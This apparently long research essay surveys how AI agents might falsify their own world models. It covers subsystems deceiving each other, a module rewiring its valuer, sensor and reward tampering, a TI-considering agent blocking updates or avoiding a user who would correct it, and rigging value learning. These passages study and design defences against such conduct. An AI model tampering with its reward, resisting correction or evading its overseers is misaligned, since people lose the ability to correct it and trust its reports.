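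Accuracy therefore helps an agent only where it can change a choice. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that agents with very different goals will tend to value many kinds of information as a means to those goals, but that information has no value to them if it never affects a decision. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about designing models, which need to capture only the properties relevant to their purpose. To protect the house, the agent by the river has a reason to learn the water level but not to count the fish. Similarly, Hibbard's agent needed to watch the hidden variable only because it had to guess it.

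An agent may also miss a worthwhile large improvement. Going from 60 to 70 per cent reliability saves nothing and going from 70 to 80 saves 0.2, but going from 80 to 90 saves 3.4. An agent that made small improvements one at a time, and dropped any that used more than it saved, would stop before it reached the useful range.

### Information that costs something

On the same figures, the agent should pay at most 0.2 for the 80 per cent gauge, 3.6 for the 90 per cent one and 7 for the perfect one. If every gauge cost 1, the agent would do better with no gauge than with the 80 per cent one.

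Bostrom notes that knowledge takes time, effort, storage and processing, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. He compares this with the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Even consistency is not always worth the effort. If an agent's probabilities break the laws of probability, a clever bookmaker can sell it a set of bets that lose money whatever happens. But an agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker has little reason to correct its probabilities.

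Declining to buy information leaves the map vague, which is different from making it false.

### Beliefs that affect what others do

Checking the river can change how other people behave even when it does not affect the river. Suppose a neighbour lays sandbags for free at any house whose owner has no way to check the water. The agent's expected loss is then zero without a gauge and 3 with a perfect one, so it should avoid the gauge. Bostrom mentions several similar situations where an agent gains from ignorance because others can see what it knows, because it needs to make a credible commitment, or because others have preferences about its beliefs.

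A false belief can be useful for the same reason. Suppose the agent is about to sell the house to a buyer who can detect lies, and sincerely believing that the river never rises would add 25 to the price. The agent would then leave the house unprotected tonight, which raises its expected cost from 10 to 30. The belief adds 25 and loses 20, so an agent that scores plans by their effects on the world would adopt it if it could. If the belief added only 15 to the price, the agent would reject it.

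This limits the protection that world-scoring gives. A world-scoring agent doesn't count a false belief as an achievement in itself, but it may still corrupt its own model when doing so has good enough effects elsewhere. It at least weighs the damage, whereas a belief-scoring agent would adopt the false belief even if it didn't raise the price.

### Beliefs that are pleasant in themselves

People often enjoy looking forward to things, so an optimistic belief can make them happier before the outcome arrives. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) models this as a trade-off between pleasant anticipation and worse decisions. In its two-period example, an investor chooses a portfolio in the first period and spends the proceeds in the second. The investor's well-being is the average of the utility they anticipate in the first period, given their own beliefs (belief-scoring), and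 the utility they receive in the second (world-scoring). Beliefs are "optimal" if they maximise the expected value of this average.

If the agent by the river had a similar measure of well-being, accurate beliefs would give it an anticipated cost of 10 and an actual cost of 10. If it were certain that the river was low, its anticipated cost would be 0 and its actual expected cost would be 30. With equal weights, the average is 10 for accurate beliefs and 15 for the false belief, so accurate beliefs are better by this measure. The false belief would be better if anticipation had more than two thirds of the weight.

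Small distortions are harder to rule out when the decision can vary by degrees, as with the size of an investment. Near the best plan, a slight change of plan does almost no harm, but even slight optimism is pleasant. Suppose each percentage point of optimism adds 1 to anticipation, while the real loss is 0.1 times the square of the error. One point of optimism then gains 1 and loses 0.1. Five points gain 5 and lose 2.5, which is the best net result, and at ten points the gain and the loss cancel out. Brunnermeier and Parker find that some bias is typical for this reason. In one of their examples, the true chance that an asset does well is 75 per cent, but no investor in the resulting market believes this. Of the investors, 78 per cent put the chance at 82 per cent and buy the asset, while the other 22 per cent put it at 38 per cent and bet against it.

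Accurate beliefs would be optimal in this model if well-being depended only on the final outcome. The model also requires that people don't know their beliefs are distorted, because otherwise they could work out the true probabilities. An agent scored on its own beliefs faces the same difficulty when it has to forget that it painted the gauge.

The pleasure of anticipation is real, so a person who values it isn't necessarily making a mistake by holding a false belief. Whether an artificial agent values anything similar depends on its utility function. A designer who wants a robot to clean the floor has no obvious reason to make it value the anticipation of a clean floor.

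### False beliefs and evolution

If false beliefs can be useful, evolution might have favoured some of them. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) separate false beliefs that result from a breakdown in the system that forms beliefs from those that arise when it works normally. Most of the second group could be by-products of a system that is useful overall. They also looked for false beliefs that are adaptive in themselves and concluded that, among the candidates they surveyed, only positive illusions qualified, meaning unrealistically favourable beliefs about, for instance, one's own abilities or prospects.

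Wilson and Lynn (2010) object that the example is weak, but they accept the general idea and take it further. They expect beliefs to be accurate only to the extent that accuracy improves fitness, and they think adaptive belief systems rely heavily on false beliefs. Other critics doubt that there is convincing evidence for any adaptive false belief. McKay and Dennett's reply, *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, takes a position between the two groups. Given this disagreement, it seems plausible but unsettled that people have useful illusions.

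Even if such illusions exist, evolution selected them for their real effects on survival and reproduction. For example, an illusion might help a person by making them try harder. A planner that can choose its level of effort directly would get the same benefit without the false belief. Trained systems may not be able to do this, and training that rewards results could preserve a false belief that happens to improve those results.

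### Capable agents and their models of the world

The theorem on free information shows that accurate beliefs help an agent choose. More recent theorems show the converse, that an agent that chooses well has accurate beliefs, under certain assumptions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision, which doesn't affect its environment. They assume that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, and that the agent keeps its regret low under a large set of changes to the environment. Regret is the expected utility the agent loses compared with the best possible decision. The agent knows which change has happened but can't retrain after it.

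Under these assumptions, an observer who knows the utility function can almost always reconstruct a causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions. A causal model represents which variables influence which, so it can be used to predict the effects of interventions. The reconstructed model includes only variables that influence the utility. It is exact if the agent's decisions are optimal, and for small regret its error grows in proportion to the regret.

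The flood example shows how a decision can reveal a probability. Suppose engineers use a dam to hold the river low on randomly chosen nights, and tell the agent the share of nights on which they leave the river alone. The agent lays sandbags when the chance of a high river is above 10 per cent. If it stops laying them once that share falls below one third, an observer can infer that the natural chance of a high river is 10 per cent divided by one third, or 30 per cent. To stop at the right point, the agent's behaviour must depend on that figure, wherever and however the agent stores it.

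Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that act over many steps. The environment has a finite number of states, its rules don't change, and any state is reachable from any other. The agent sees the full state. It accepts goals made up of as many as n subgoals in sequence, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From its choices, an observer can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

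√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for goals with 101 subgoals and 0.02 for goals with 1,001. The observer gets the estimate by offering the agent a choice between two goals, such as getting a certain result at most k times in a series of attempts or getting it more than k times. The value of k at which the agent changes its choice indicates how likely the result is.

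Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the assumption about δ, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. They became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if they are optimal. A capable agent's model could also omit rare events, such as a flood, or be badly wrong about them. With 101 subgoals and δ at 0.1, the error bound for an event with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability.

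Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, and assumes competence at fewer goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, covers the same two cases and assumes low regret only on average. He also shows that an agent with low regret can't treat two histories as the same if they call for opposite and confident predictions. This holds only for distinctions that the agent's tasks test.

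An agent that is good at a single task may know much less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an environment with n states and m actions whose rules are initially unknown. It proves that learning which policy is optimal for one reward function provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, as long as the function doesn't reward every state equally. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full description would need 1,900 separate probabilities.

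### Accurate models and the agent's goals

None of these theorems shows that a capable agent will care about the world. Richens and colleagues take the agent's goals as given and use them to recover its model. They note that their proof shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Richens and Everitt show that an accurate causal model can serve any objective defined on the same environment. If the environment includes the agent's sensors and memory, one such objective is to make the agent's later beliefs as pleasant as possible. An agent with this objective also needs an accurate model, at least until it acts, because it has to predict which changes will deceive it and for how long.

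The theorems suggest that an agent can't falsify much of its model and remain good at a wide range of tasks. If it believed a painted river gauge, it would start to fail at tasks that depend on the river. But it could keep the rest of its model accurate, and the theorems don't imply that it would care about failing.

They also leave open whether the agent's model distinguishes the world from the agent's observations of it. In the 2025 theorem the agent sees the full state, so no sensor can mislead it. Nayebi allows for hidden states, but his tests require the agent to predict future observations. So a model that didn't distinguish the river from the gauge could pass every test about what the gauge will read.

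## Which part of the agent may change the map

A planner that scores plans by their effects on the world gains nothing directly from a false map. But the planner is only one part of an agent. It relies on a predictive model that changes as the agent learns, and it must apply its goal to whatever that model currently represents. The incentive to falsify the map can therefore return in two ways. One part of the agent may do better by giving another false information, or an update to the model may change which actions seem to serve the goal.

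### A belief-seeking part and a goal-seeking part

Demski and Garrabrant sketch an agent with a goal-seeking (instrumental) part and a belief-seeking (epistemic) part. The goal-seeking part judges its success by the belief-seeking part's conclusions. If the agent's job is to keep a cellar dry, the goal-seeking part can improve its record either by keeping it dry or by arranging evidence that misleads the belief-seeking part into concluding that it is dry.

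Suppose the goal-seeking part gains 100 points when the agent concludes that the cellar is dry, loses 10 for keeping it dry, and loses 2 for arranging false evidence. The honest plan scores 90. If the false evidence works with probability f, the dishonest plan scores 100f − 2, which is higher once f passes 0.92. The honest plan therefore scores higher if the belief-seeking part catches just one fake in ten. If keeping the cellar dry took away 60 points instead, the threshold would fall to 0.42, and the belief-seeking part would have to catch more than half of the fakes.

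The value of f depends on the two parts' relative capabilities. Upgrading the goal-seeking part can push f past the threshold even if neither part's aim changes. For this reason, Demski and Garrabrant want designs with "robustness to relative scale", which don't rely on the parts being similarly powerful. They compare the problem to one in generative adversarial networks, a machine-learning method that trains two networks against each other. Training can fail if one network gets too strong, because the contest then provides no signal to learn from.

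They trace the problem to the way an agent divides work among its subsystems. An agent that builds houses might leave the stairs to a subsystem. That subsystem needs to aim for stairs that suit the house, but if it had the agent's whole goal, it would be a second house-building agent. With less than the whole goal, it has to pursue a stand-in, such as how highly the wider system rates its stairs.

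In the comments on *Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), an online version of the argument, a reader asked how a belief-seeking part could be too strong. Garrabrant replied by describing the reverse case. Suppose this part is a superintelligent agent that controls the map and wants it to match the territory. It might first make the map slightly wrong, in a way that tricks the rest of the agent into giving it more control. It could then use that control to make the world more predictable, for instance by destroying surprising things. The map would end up accurate because the world had changed to fit it.

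Garrabrant considers this unrealistic. He thinks designers would more likely ask for a map that beats the other maps in some class, and he expects the system to fail in a random way before it fails in such a tidy one. In the same discussion, David Manheim gave plainer examples of truth-seeking that harms the goal. In one, a self-driving car may not know whether hitting pedestrians at 35 miles an hour injures them or kills them, but it should not gather data to find out. The car could make this mistake without one part deceiving another, if its belief-seeking part had too much influence over what it does.

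### Armstrong's five modules

Stuart Armstrong's post *Superintelligence and wireheading* raises the same worry about agents whose utility function refers to real states of the world. He divides such an agent into five modules: I interprets evidence and estimates the state of the world, S suggests plans, P predicts their outcomes, V values those outcomes, and D makes the final decision. In an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, D only picks the plan that V rates highest.

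Armstrong asks what happens if D becomes very good at getting high ratings from V. It could choose actions now that lead V to give inflated ratings later, or it could rewire V. Afterwards it would protect V so that the high ratings continue.

Whether D would do this depends on how its designers score it. Suppose V scores a day of honest work at 8 and a day spent rewiring V at 2, but scores every day at 10 once it has been rewired. Over ten days, honest work earns 80 points, while rewiring earns 2 + 9 × 10 = 92. If D tries to maximize its total over the ten days, it will rewire V. If D only picks the best-rated option for the current day, it will choose honest work, because 8 is more than 2.

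A commenter on the post asked why anyone would train D to improve the ratings of future decisions instead of the quality of the present one. Armstrong had also suggested that S, P or I might influence the other modules to get more resources for their own calculations. The commenter replied that these modules only have to solve their current search or prediction problem, and that any plan to acquire resources would go to V for approval. These replies seem right for modules that do only their assigned jobs. Armstrong's case requires a module that gains from ratings over time and can affect V without V's approval. Designers would have little reason to build such a module, but training might produce one by accident.

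Armstrong also describes a simpler failure. If P has a rough model of what a human is and suddenly gets far more computing power, it may find matches for that model everywhere and predict that rocks and waterfalls will answer questions. Such an agent would mostly be useless. If V broke down in the same way while the other modules kept working, the agent would competently pursue random values, which Armstrong thinks could count as a form of wireheading. This failure isn't map falsification, because no part of the agent chose or kept the error to get a better score.

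### Whether real agents have rival parts

Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge the obvious objection that agents aren't built out of smaller agents with plans of their own. Rohin Shah, commenting on *Subsystem Alignment*, pointed out that a part can pursue a subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions or only by normal methods. When he writes a post, he aims to write a good one without thinking about his wider goals, but he doesn't recheck every word to make it as good as possible.

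Shah thought the design's bigger flaw was that the belief-seeking part doesn't observe the agent's actions. If it could see the goal-seeking part arranging the evidence, it could discount that evidence. Hibbard's proposal relies on the same safeguard, since it computes utility from a history that includes the agent's actions.

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, argued that engineers already contain such problems by limiting what a component can do. One of nostalgebraist's own models only chooses which items to show a user, and even a superhuman system could do little harm by making that choice. Manheim replied that the underlying difficulty remains however smart a component is, because the designers can't pass the full objective to any of them.

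Demski and Garrabrant answer the objection by saying that conflict between an agent's parts is hard to avoid, and harder when nobody built the parts intentionally. Machine-learning engineers often search a large space of programs for one that performs well, and the program they find may itself pursue an objective. That objective must have been useful during the search, but it may not be the one the engineers had in mind.

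The essay *reward is not enough* suggests a stronger reply, in which no part of the agent has to plan anything. In its thought experiment, a deity redesigns a man called Ned so that every bad experience adjusts his whole brain to make similar experiences less likely. Ned goes camping and wakes to see a huge spider running towards him. The adjustment affects both the parts of his brain that interpret what he sees and the parts that choose what he does, so he might learn to check his tent, but he might also learn not to recognise spiders. The essay calls this wishful thinking, and its author describes it in the comments as more or less a version of wireheading.

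A small calculation shows how this could work in software. Suppose the agent by the river has run out of sandbags, so that if it believes the river will run high with probability p, it expects a loss of 100p. Its designers train the predictor to minimise the average squared error of its forecasts, but by mistake they add a small fraction λ of the expected loss. For a river that is high on 30 per cent of nights, the total is smallest when

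p = 0.3 − 50λ

When λ is zero, the predictor learns the true figure. At 0.004 it learns 10 per cent, and at 0.006 it learns that the river never rises. The last two forecasts are false because training partly rewarded good news, even though the predictor does not plan and has no stake in the cellar.

On this account, dividing the agent into parts is a protection as well as a danger. *reward is not enough* cites Demski's description of actor-critic learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, as a two-tier system. Reward trains the instrumental tier but not the epistemic tier, to avoid wishful thinking. The essay adds that much of the brain's processing also learns from signals other than the main reward. This has drawbacks. For example, a walker may know that a narrow footbridge is safe but be too frightened to cross it.

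So ordinary agents do have a belief-seeking part and a goal-seeking part, at least in the sense that different signals train them. Designers of learned world models can build in barriers that keep reward away from the predictor, which stops reward from shaping beliefs directly. But the goal-seeking part still chooses the actions, which determine what evidence the predictor receives. The predictor therefore also has to account for those actions, as Shah suggested.

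A critic of the essay doubted that engineers could rely on balancing an agent's parts against each other. Evolution could tune the strengths of a bird's desires over millions of birds in a stable environment, but designers of AI systems face rapid change, uncertainty about which module will become more capable, and systems that may modify themselves. The author accepted that this might be true but saw no alternative. An agent in a complicated world will have conflicting partial desires, and its training process and human overseers also act on it without sharing its current goals.

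### Fake diamonds on the lens

Even an agent without internal rivals has to cope with changes to its predictive model. Everitt and colleagues examine this with a version of their small grid of rocks and diamonds in which the agent sees only four nearby squares. The reward function counts the diamonds that appear in the agent's latest view of the goal area. Two special squares let the agent tamper with what it sees. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond to one of the four visible squares, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in the same place in the agent's view as it moves. If it tries to add a fifth, they all disappear.

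The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. A reward function with access to the agent's whole history could prevent this by giving reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and stops, which is the best route without fake diamonds. But a designer who knew enough to write that function could program the route directly.

The alternative, which Everitt and colleagues take from Hibbard, is to calculate reward from the agent's belief state, so that fake diamonds earn no reward if the agent's model accounts for them. This works only if the belief state contains the right information. Designers usually train a predictive model to forecast future observations, and this training encourages it to represent the real diamonds only if some future observation could reveal them. This condition holds in the grid because the agent sees clearly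 at the start and can clear its vision later. If the pictures were permanent and the agent had no other way to check, a model could forecast every later observation perfectly without representing the diamonds.

### Two ways of writing the same belief

The reward function also has to interpret the belief state correctly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90 per cent confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One predictive model might represent this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and its successor as (0.1, 0.9). Both are correct, because the order of the numbers is a convention.

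A fixed reward function doesn't adjust when the convention changes. Suppose state 1 is a dry cellar, state 2 is a wet one, and the reward is the first number in the belief state. The agent can run a pump or leave it off.

| Plan | Chance of a dry cellar | Old belief state | Reward | New belief state | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the pump | 90% | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 |
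| Leave it off | 20% | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.2 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 |

The old and new models give the same forecasts about the cellar, but the agent runs the pump when it uses the old model and leaves it off when it uses the new one. The change could come from tampering, or equally from further training that improved the model in other respects. Such a change is more likely with learned models, because their belief states may be the internal activity of a neural network, where no designer chose what each number means.

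### Planning for the change or ignoring it

Everitt and colleagues describe two designs for an agent that expects such a change. They call the change in preferences time-inconsistency, or TI. Both agents score the future with their present model. A TI-considering agent predicts that its later self will choose actions with whatever model it has by then, while a TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would choose all later actions with its present model. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues had drawn a similar contrast between realistic and ignorant agents for changes to the utility function.

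Suppose an update tonight will reverse the order of the numbers. The TI-considering agent foresees that after the update it will leave the pump off tomorrow, which its present model scores at 0.2. If it blocks the update, it will run the pump, which the same model scores at 0.9, so it has a reason to block the update. The TI-ignoring agent assumes that it will run the pump tomorrow in either case. It forecasts 0.9 with or without the update, so it won't make any effort to block it.

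Everitt and colleagues generalize this using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have a motive to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. In the TI-considering design, a chain runs from today's action to tomorrow's model, then to tomorrow's action, the later belief state and the reward. The TI-ignoring design breaks this chain by removing the arrow from tomorrow's model to tomorrow's action.

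Their conclusions are as follows:

- **Claim 8:** a TI-considering agent with belief-based rewards may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model.
- **Claim 9:** a TI-ignoring agent with belief-based rewards has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model.

An instrumental goal is one the agent has only as a means to reward. Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning that the model and its belief states affect the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption fails if, for example, a house buyer can detect whether the seller sincerely believes that the river never rises. Claim 9 also requires the agent to assume that its later selves won't treat their updated models as evidence about the world.

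Claim 8 is worded with "may" because a diagram can rule out a motive but can't prove that one exists. For example, the TI-considering agent has no reason to block the update if someone also changes the reward function to read the second number instead of the first. If the new model is more accurate too, the agent should welcome the update.

Claim 9 is stronger, but it has limits. The TI-ignoring agent won't falsify its model, but it won't protect the model either. In the pump example, it forecasts 0.9, accepts the update, and ends up with a wet cellar nearly every time it would have mattered. The claim also doesn't guarantee that the reward function scores belief states correctly. If it scores some of them as success when they aren't, the agent can aim for those. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that doesn't tamper with its model at least preserves a stable relation between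 the world and its beliefs, so designers can in principle learn to interpret those beliefs. Further training could still disturb that relation, so designers would have to check the reward function after each update.

The choice between the designs therefore depends on whether the designers are more worried about accidents or about being unable to correct the agent. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with another grid, where the agent's initial reward function wrongly favours rocks and the user will correct it if the agent walks past them. The best plan for a TI-considering agent is to avoid the user and gather rocks. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't go out of its way to avoid the user, and gathers diamonds as intended. This example involves a change to the reward function, but the same trade-off applies to the predictive model.

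Majha and colleagues see a similar trade-off in letting an agent alter its own parts. An agent might improve its beliefs by changing how it collects data, a change its designers would want even though they hadn't planned for it. Allowing such changes makes the agent harder to predict, but forbidding them limits how much it can improve.

These results come from analysis, and Everitt and colleagues leave turning the designs into practical algorithms and testing them to later work. They cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which learns the value of the actions an agent goes on to take, may naturally be TI-considering. Q-learning, which learns the value of the best available next action, may naturally be TI-ignoring.

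### When the valued thing drops out of the theory

When an agent adopts a new model of the world, the model may have no place for the thing the agent values. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function depends on temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If quantum physics replaces the agent's theory, atoms are no longer basic or even clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them. The agent then has a better model but can't tell which states of the world are good.

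De Blanc calls this situation an ontological crisis (an agent's ontology is its set of basic categories). LessWrong's *ontological crisis* gives the human example of someone who loses faith in God and has to rebuild their goals to fit a new view of the world. Demski and Garrabrant list the problem among the open questions about agents that are part of the world they model.

De Blanc rejects defining the goal on observations, although this would avoid the crisis. The set of possible observations stays the same when the theory changes, but he argues that designers care about changes in the world, and that an agent may manipulate any signal that stands for them. He proposes translating the goal into the new model instead. If U assigns utilities to the states of the old model, and φ maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over old states, then the utility of a new state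 is the average of U over that distribution. He chooses φ so that each model can stand in for the other as closely as possible in predicting the results of each action and what the agent will observe.

His test case is a corridor. The agent thinks it has four cells, can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five cells. De Blanc's program searched for the best φ from random starting points and kept the best result of ten runs:

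| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The translated goal gives a utility of 1 to the new right end and 0 to every other cell, as most people would expect. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the same table would give the new third cell about 0.5 and the new fourth cell 1. This is right if the designer wanted the agent one step from the right end, but wrong if the designer wanted it two steps from the left end. Both goals referred to the same cell in the old model, so it couldn't distinguish them. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

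He doesn't discuss whether an agent would resist the better theory, but Claim 8 suggests that it might. Hibbard comes close to the same conclusion about his own design, in which a fixed procedure derives the utility function from the latest model, so a new model also brings a new utility function. He warns that the agent might calculate that it can best serve its current function by removing the updates from its own definition. Armstrong (2015) argues more generally in *Motivated Value Selection* that most values would lead an agent to prevent further changes to them, and that the problem is worse for an agent that keeps learning its values while it operates.

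Suppose de Blanc's agent predicts that if it keeps classical physics, it will hold the right temperature on 90 of the next 100 days. If it adopts quantum physics and its goal is translated faithfully, it would do so on 98 days. If the translation fails, its later self will have no reason to control the temperature, which will be right on only 10 days, by luck. If the probability of a faithful translation is q, adopting quantum physics gives an expected 98q + 10(1 − q) good days, which exceeds 90 only if q is above about 91 per cent. Below that, a TI-considering agent does better by keeping the worse theory.

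This agent keeps the old theory because it expects the new one to change what it does, not because it values a false map for its own sake. An agent that scores its later beliefs would have a more direct motive. Suppose such an agent wants to fill a tank with phlogiston, a substance that early chemists thought burning things released. It is 40 per cent confident that phlogiston exists, and if it does, the tank holds 100 units, so the agent's present forecast is 40 units. If it could make itself certain that phlogiston exists, its later map would show 100 units, so it would falsify its map.

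Designers can weaken the first motive by supplying a translation that the agent trusts. De Blanc suggests preparing translations for many possible ontologies before switching the agent on. Making the agent TI-ignoring would remove the motive, but the agent would then accept a theory that left it with no usable goal. Neither measure helps with the phlogiston agent, which instead has to stop scoring its later beliefs.

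Even that change might not produce the behaviour its designers want. If the agent scores plans by their effects on the world and cares only about phlogiston, its actions make no difference to its utility in worlds where phlogiston doesn't exist. It will therefore choose whatever works best if phlogiston exists, even when it is 99 per cent sure that phlogiston doesn't. It would go on filling the tank even though its map was accurate.

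## Falsifying the evidence about what is good

An agent that wants a dry cellar or a tank of phlogiston is given its goal at the start, but many agents are designed to learn their goal from evidence, such as rewards, instructions or people's choices. Such an agent's model of the world includes beliefs about what is valuable, and it can falsify those too. If it can influence the evidence to favour a goal that is easy to meet, it will come to believe that it is doing well without having improved anything.

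In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong points out that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has some values while it learns others. Its existing values affect how willing it is to learn and how likely it is to manipulate the process. A robot gains nothing from a particular answer about the boiling point of water. But if it is unsure whether its owner wants the whole house cleaned or only the hall, it has a reason to prefer the hall, because that would be less work.

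### Two beliefs about the same reward

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* proposes a design for such agents. The designers supply a set of candidate utility functions, and the agent uses its rewards to work out which of them is the true one. It keeps two kinds of belief:

- **B** concerns what will happen. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will report reward r in that state.
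- **C** concerns what is valuable. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function. Adding up C(u) over all the functions that give state s the value r produces C(r | s), the probability that the true function would give s that value.

Suppose a housekeeping robot doesn't know whether its owner wants the piano polished. A polished piano is worth 1 on one candidate function and 0 on the other, and the robot thinks the two functions are equally likely. It could instead dust the shelves, which is worth 0.8 on both. The owner rates the result, and a sensor passes the rating to the robot. The robot could also polish the piano and jam the sensor so that it always reports 1.

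Under the robot's current beliefs, a polished piano is worth 0.5, whatever the sensor reports. But the robot updates C by discarding every function inconsistent with the reported reward. After a report of 1, only the function that favours polishing remains, and it assigns the polished piano a value of 1. The robot can foresee this, so it values the jammed sensor at 1 and prefers it to dusting. Everitt and Hutter prove that this happens in general. Every function that remains after a reward of r assigns the state a value of r, so an agent that scores plans by what it will later believe about value, with no further constraint, behaves exactly like a reward-maximiser.

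B predicts that the sensor will report 1 regardless, but the agent mistakenly updates C as if the report were the owner's opinion. An agent that allowed for the jam would learn nothing from the report and go on valuing the piano at 0.5. Everitt and Hutter don't build this allowance into the update, because the designers may be unable to find the part of a learned model that represents the sensor's state.

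### The consistency rule

Their solution is to restrict the agent's actions. The agent may take an action only if, for every state s that the action might lead to and every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

In words, the reward the agent expects to see must have the same probabilities as the reward the true utility function would give.

| Plan | Reward predicted by B | Reward predicted by C | Value without the rule | Does the rule allow it? |
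| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polish the piano, jam the sensor at 1 | 1 for certain | 1 or 0, half each | 1 | No |
| Polish the piano, leave the sensor alone | 1 or 0, half each | 1 or 0, half each | 0.5 | Yes |
| Dust the shelves | 0.8 for certain | 0.8 for certain | 0.8 | Yes |

The jammed sensor fails because a reward of 1 has probability 1 under B but only one half under C. The robot dusts the shelves.

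The theorem is that, for an agent that obeys the rule, the value of an action reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

where the sum runs over all states s and candidate functions u. The reported reward has dropped out, and the agent scores each state by its present beliefs about value. The proof uses Bayes' rule, which gives each function a new probability of C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s), where C(r | s, u) is 1 if u gives s the value r and 0 otherwise. To find the average new probability, the agent weights this by B(r | s). When B and C agree, B(r | s) cancels the denominator and the average is C(u) again.

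The agent can still learn about value, but it can't expect its choice of action to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in the fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. Jamming the sensor is like looking into the fridge while holding up a picture of milk.

The paper's example is a chess agent that believes losing is worth −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. A neutral position is worth 0 in both cases. Without the rule, the agent loses on purpose, sets its sensor to report 1, and concludes that losing was the goal. With the rule, the expected value of losing is −1/3, so the agent chooses the neutral position.

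The rule is attractive because nobody has to list the ways of tampering with a sensor. The designers only need to be able to query the agent's probabilities. The rule does let some tampering through. In the neutral position both functions predict a reward of 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 passes. Everitt and Hutter accept that an agent might delude itself this way by accident, but it would have no incentive to.

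They also tested the design in a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensors: working, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. A reward-maximiser always chose a sensor stuck at 3. Under most settings, the rule allowed the other agent to choose only states with a working sensor. Both agents knew in advance what every sensor would do, so the test checks the algebra more than it shows how the design would work with learned models. If B didn't predict that a sensor was stuck, the rule would not exclude it.

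### Where C comes from

The theorem assumes that B and C agree whenever the sensor works. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to build a C that meets this condition, but they consider two approaches.

One way to find C is to start from B, which any model-based agent has, and use a few states where the designers are sure that the sensor works. If the robot predicts a reward of 1 for a polished piano with probability one half, and its sensor is known to work in that state, then the utility function that favours polishing must have probability one half. Larger cases require solving a set of linear equations. In the toy model, two well-chosen states were enough to recover the probabilities of ten functions. But the true utility function may not be in the designers' set, and no C over that set may match B exactly. Nobody had worked out how much error the theorem tolerates.

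The other route derives B from C. To do this, the designers must specify how the owner's rating turns into the reported reward in every state, including states with a damaged sensor. Everitt and Hutter fear that this is too hard in most settings. Designers who could do it wouldn't need the rule, since they could tell the agent to maximise the owner's rating directly.

The rule is also very strict, because it applies to every state with a probability above zero. It forbids any action with even a one-in-a-million chance of jamming the sensor, which may rule out every action a physical robot could take. Everitt and Hutter ask whether agreement on average would be enough.

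The paper rejects a seemingly simpler design, an agent that maximises the formula in the theorem, because such an agent would either never revise C or have a different goal after each revision. In the second case, it would have a reason to stop learning, so that its later selves kept its current goal.

### Learning a goal over many steps

The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a goal while pursuing it. In its example, a child will become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent to settle which. Banking is the easier goal, worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, while medicine is worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. The effect of choosing one parent over the other depends on the parents.

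| The parents' answers | What the child's choice does | Name for the learning process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both give the same answer, equally likely to be either career | Nothing, since asking either parent reveals the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Leaves the odds at one half, but decides whose answer counts | Unriggable |
| The mother says banker, the father says doctor | Decides the career | Riggable |

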